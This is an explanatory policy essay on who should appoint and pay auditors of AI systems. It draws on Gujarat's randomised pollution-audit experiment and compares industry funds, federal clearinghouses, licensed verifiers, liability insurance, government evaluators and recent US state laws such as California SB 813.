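Suppose a provider with a turnover of €1 billion could save €1 million by skipping proper bias tests. The maximum fine is €30 million, and an inspector would find the fault half the time. If authorities inspect 1% of providers, the expected fine is at most €150,000, so skipping the tests is profitable. If they inspect 10% and impose the maximum fine, the expected fine rises to €1.5 million and skipping the tests loses money. Companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and orders to withdraw a product, and many would test properly anyway. But because skipping tests can be profitable when inspections are rare, a provider's declaration deserves little trust if nobody ever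 checks the file behind it.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a different objection from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury argues that when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", the results can be biased and may not hold in other settings. This can happen without dishonesty. The company with the hiring tool may have chosen the median because that was its usual measure, and an inspector would need to think of the shortlist to notice the problem.

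There is little direct evidence on either side. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare declarations made under them with what inspectors find. The Frontier Model Forum gives no figures to show that internal checks are accurate. Although it speaks for developers, it concedes that outsiders who rerun tests often find subtle but important problems, such as biased scoring or mistakes in how the original test was run.

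The indirect evidence supports inspection, but not every kind of outside check. METR compared Anthropic's two risk reports and found a doubt that the public version had left out. But New York City missed many possible violations that state auditors later found, so a weak inspector may add little. An outside certificate can also be weak, because most providers that need a notified body can look for a lenient one, as car owners did with their inspectors.

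Once the rules apply, EU authorities could estimate at little expense how many declarations are wrong by inspecting a random sample of declared systems as well as those that attract complaints. Complaints alone would not show this, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the other applicants.

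## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Most EU companies that need an outside certificate can choose a lenient certifier, and employers in New York can replace a strict auditor every year. In a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies lose that choice (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

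### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Since 1996, a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

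Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulate matter (dust and soot), auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

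### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
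4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor who invents readings at more plants runs a greater risk of a re-check. If each plant has a separate 20% chance of a re-check and the auditor invents the readings at five, the chance that the colleges visit at least one of them is 67%.

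The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut in emissions. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small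 to distinguish from chance.

The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. New York's hiring law sets no penalty of its own for a bad audit result.

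### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new system got all the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The one clue about the effect of paying for accuracy is that the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But this compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed at the same time.

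The parts also depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even with re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have to skip some of them.

Gujarat kept only some of the package. J-PAL reports that since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and that plants pay a fixed cost. But 3ie, which helped fund the study, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the on-site re-checks had still not begun four years later. The 80% fall is therefore weak evidence for the system Gujarat adopted. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but kept letting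 plants certify their own compliance.

### What carries over to AI audits

Like many plans for AI audits, Gujarat's old system certified auditors, threatened to strike them off, and let clients choose and pay them. Its failure suggests that certification may achieve little if nobody checks the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every such market have poor incentives to tell the truth, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Reputation may matter more in a market with a few large audit firms. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more.

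The re-checks are the hardest part to copy. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team could repeat a reading cheaply within days. AI has few such limits or standard methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. When a second team gets a different failure rate, the first team may have been careless, but the difference may also have another cause, such as chance or an unannounced update to the model.

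Bonuses for accuracy could backfire. An auditor paid for matching a re-check of its results would have a reason to use the same questions and judge model as the re-checkers. The two would then agree more often, including when both were wrong.

Re-checks suit the parts of an AI audit that most resemble a pollution reading. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the prompts on the recorded version of the model and have people score a sample of the transcripts. This would catch an auditor who invented results or used a careless scoring rule. Re-checking would be much less useful for a judgement such as METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, because if the second team guessed differently, that would not show which team was wrong.

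Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and the regulator had certified them all for the same kind of audit. If only two AI evaluators are qualified to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer still has a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers. AI auditors may also need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex.

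### Five arrangements for AI

Disclosure rules such as AEF-1 let readers learn about an auditor's ties, while most of the proposals below are meant to change those ties. A bad audit may harm the public under any of them, so the last column lists the consequences for those responsible.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who loses from a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, by a formula | The auditor, if the fund stops using it |
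| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Developers that opt in | The auditor, if it loses its accreditation |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The verifier, if it loses its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer, which pays the claims |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Officials, if the public finds out |

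### A pooled industry fund

In 2025, Tech Policy Press published a plan for leading AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The plan is modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865.

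The fund's main advantage is that companies could set it up without waiting for a law. Its budget would grow with the industry, and no assessor would have to ask the company it was testing for its next contract.

But the companies might still influence the fund together. If five companies contributed equally, each would provide 20% of the fund's income, above the level at which other professions start to worry about a single client. All five might prefer assessors who don't delay releases. To address this, the plan would put an independent non-profit in charge, with input from civil society as well as industry. This should also ease worries about competitors pooling their money. The plan would also rotate assessors, give them a protected way to report interference and punish companies that retaliate.

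These rules would make it harder for one company to punish one assessor. They wouldn't stop a company from leaving a voluntary fund after a bad report, and if the largest contributor left, every assessor's budget would shrink. A law could solve this by making contributions compulsory, but the fund would then lose the advantage of being possible without legislation.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, collect fees from developers that opt in and assign auditors to audits. Of the five arrangements, this is the closest to Gujarat's because developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market, which would make random assignment easier.

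The Federation argues that the United States can't simply leave the work to its existing agencies, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

A president who can pressure an agency may be able to pressure a federal clearinghouse too. An official could assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic. A random draw among qualified auditors, like the one in Gujarat's software, would make this much harder. Officials could still decide who qualifies, so the accreditation rules would need to be public and specific.

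A separate weakness is that developers opt in. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, so the public would mostly see audits of the companies with the least to hide. Developers that stayed out would lose business if government buyers or large customers insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse. Otherwise, only a legal requirement would bring in the most reluctant companies.

### Licensed verifiers chosen by developers

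Under a third model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that compete to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation.

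Supporters point out that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. A verifier that works with the technology every day can change its tests within weeks. Competition should reward verifiers that find better and cheaper methods.

AI Frontiers objects that competition can also reward leniency, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers.

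Verifiers have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the new state laws, compares verifiers to the big accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Enron had already failed by then, so Andersen's collapse came too late to protect the people who had relied on its audits. Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false readings even though they could lose their certification.

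The threat would be more convincing if the licensing body regularly re-checked a random sample of each verifier's tests. It could then compare error rates and suspend the worst verifiers before a disaster exposed them. This would add Gujarat's re-checks to the model while still letting developers choose their verifier. Nobody has tested that combination, and Duflo and colleagues expect re-checks to be weaker when auditors still depend on their clients to rehire them.

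### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger loses its own money when victims make claims, so it has a reason to examine the model carefully or hire someone who will. Developers can still shop for a lenient insurer, but one that is too lenient will tend to lose money.

An insurer's incentive to have a model audited depends on the size of the harm it covers. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage, for which its developer is liable. The developer's insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If an audit costs $500,000 and leads to changes that halve the risk, the insurer's expected payout falls by $1 million a year, so it will want the audit.

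Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the insurer's policy covers at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An audit that costs $5 million and halves the risk would be worthwhile for the public, because it would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. But it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer won't pay for it.

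Tech Policy Press says that insurance is harder to design for AI than for cars because one failure could affect many people around the world at once. It wants strong liability laws to accompany insurance, since an insurer has little reason to care about harm for which courts never hold the developer responsible. A government could require much larger policies, but perhaps few insurers could offer them. It may therefore make more sense to use insurance for ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice, and a different arrangement for catastrophes.

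Insurance also does little for reproducibility. An insurer has good reason to keep its tests secret, because its assessment is valuable to rivals. Outsiders might learn the premium, but they couldn't tell whether a high one reflected a dangerous model, a cautious insurer or a lack of competition. Requiring insurers by law to publish their tests would help, although each insurer might then spend less on developing them.

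### Government evaluators

A government can also test models itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared audits in nine high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants are examples.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Officials can have security clearances and legal powers of access, and they don't depend on developers for fees. Private auditors could more efficiently check a company's management and security, or test models from the outside, under public supervision. Their comparison of how governments divide the work doesn't measure whether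 the audits succeed. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

The United States is far from that. Its federal testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry.

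Politics could also bias an evaluator against a company. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to The Next Web, the reported reason was Burns's connection to Anthropic, a former employer that was in conflict with the administration. Burns had already left the company and given up valuable stock to take the job. Those steps might have satisfied a conflict-of-interest rule, but a government that is fighting a company can also have a conflict of interest.

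Secrecy makes such bias hard to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over how little federal agencies have revealed about their testing of advanced models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the purpose of such testing is to build public trust, which secret tests can't do. Some tests, especially those involving weapons, have to stay secret, but this doesn't explain why a testing body would publish nothing.

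Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money, as supporters argue, but they wouldn't address the worry about altered findings. American car safety testing is a better model. Government staff crash cars into walls, analyse the results and publish the data, so that outside engineers can challenge the conclusions. Congress could require an AI testing body to publish its methods and main results by a deadline and, if the courts allowed it, protect the body's director from dismissal without cause. Even then, an evaluator with $10 million a year could test only a small part of what developers build.

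### What American laws had adopted by December 2026

Most of the new American laws and bills use private auditors whom developers choose. The White House accord also promises outside checks but does not settle who should appoint the people who carry them out.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
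| California SB 813 | Law | Sets up a process for designating IVOs, which developers may choose to use |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering AI audits |
| Connecticut's AI law | Law | Allows a pilot with up to five approved IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Orders a study of how to license IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | As introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs |

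Illinois is the only one of these states that already requires audits of advanced models. According to Transparency Coalition, its law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. In Connecticut, a certificate from an approved independent verification organization (IVO) would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. The federal bill would go further than California or Connecticut by making audits compulsory and having the verifiers report to federal overseers. However, the developer would still typically choose and pay the verifier.

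The text of California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, gives the most detail on independence. When the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether to designate an IVO, it must consider whether the organisation:

- manages its conflicts of interest and prevents financial ties from affecting its judgement;
- accepts only "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, with no payment that depends on the result;
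- has no operational or management dependence on that company;
- is free from the company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

The ban on pay tied to results doesn't stop a developer from rehiring only lenient IVOs. The law also doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client, or require its staff to wait before joining a company they have assessed.

SB 813 requires an IVO to report changes in its funding each year, along with a summary of its methods. The IVO can redact trade secrets and some other information from this report, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 813 doesn't require the IVO to publish the results of its audits.

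Since SB 813 is voluntary, a developer's main reason to use an IVO may be the audit's effect in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have made certificates very valuable to developers and given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim for damages, so a court can give less weight to an audit by a firm with close ties to the developer.

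AB 1405 adds standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors on the state register, CIO Dive reports. A 2025 version, which a committee of the California Legislature analysed, would have let auditors reveal a client's confidential information only with written permission or in a few listed cases, such as a court order or an official inquiry. Such a rule protects trade secrets and lets regulators ask questions, but would make it hard for an auditor to share confidential transcripts with an outside team that wanted to reproduce the results.

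California has until 1 January 2028 to write its detailed criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The criteria in the law are a minimum, so the agency could add a waiting period or a limit on income from a single developer. Virginia's study could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. That would let its legislators choose a different arrangement before any developer there has hired a verifier. They could, for example, let developers pay but have the state draw the auditor's name from a register and re-check a sample of the work.
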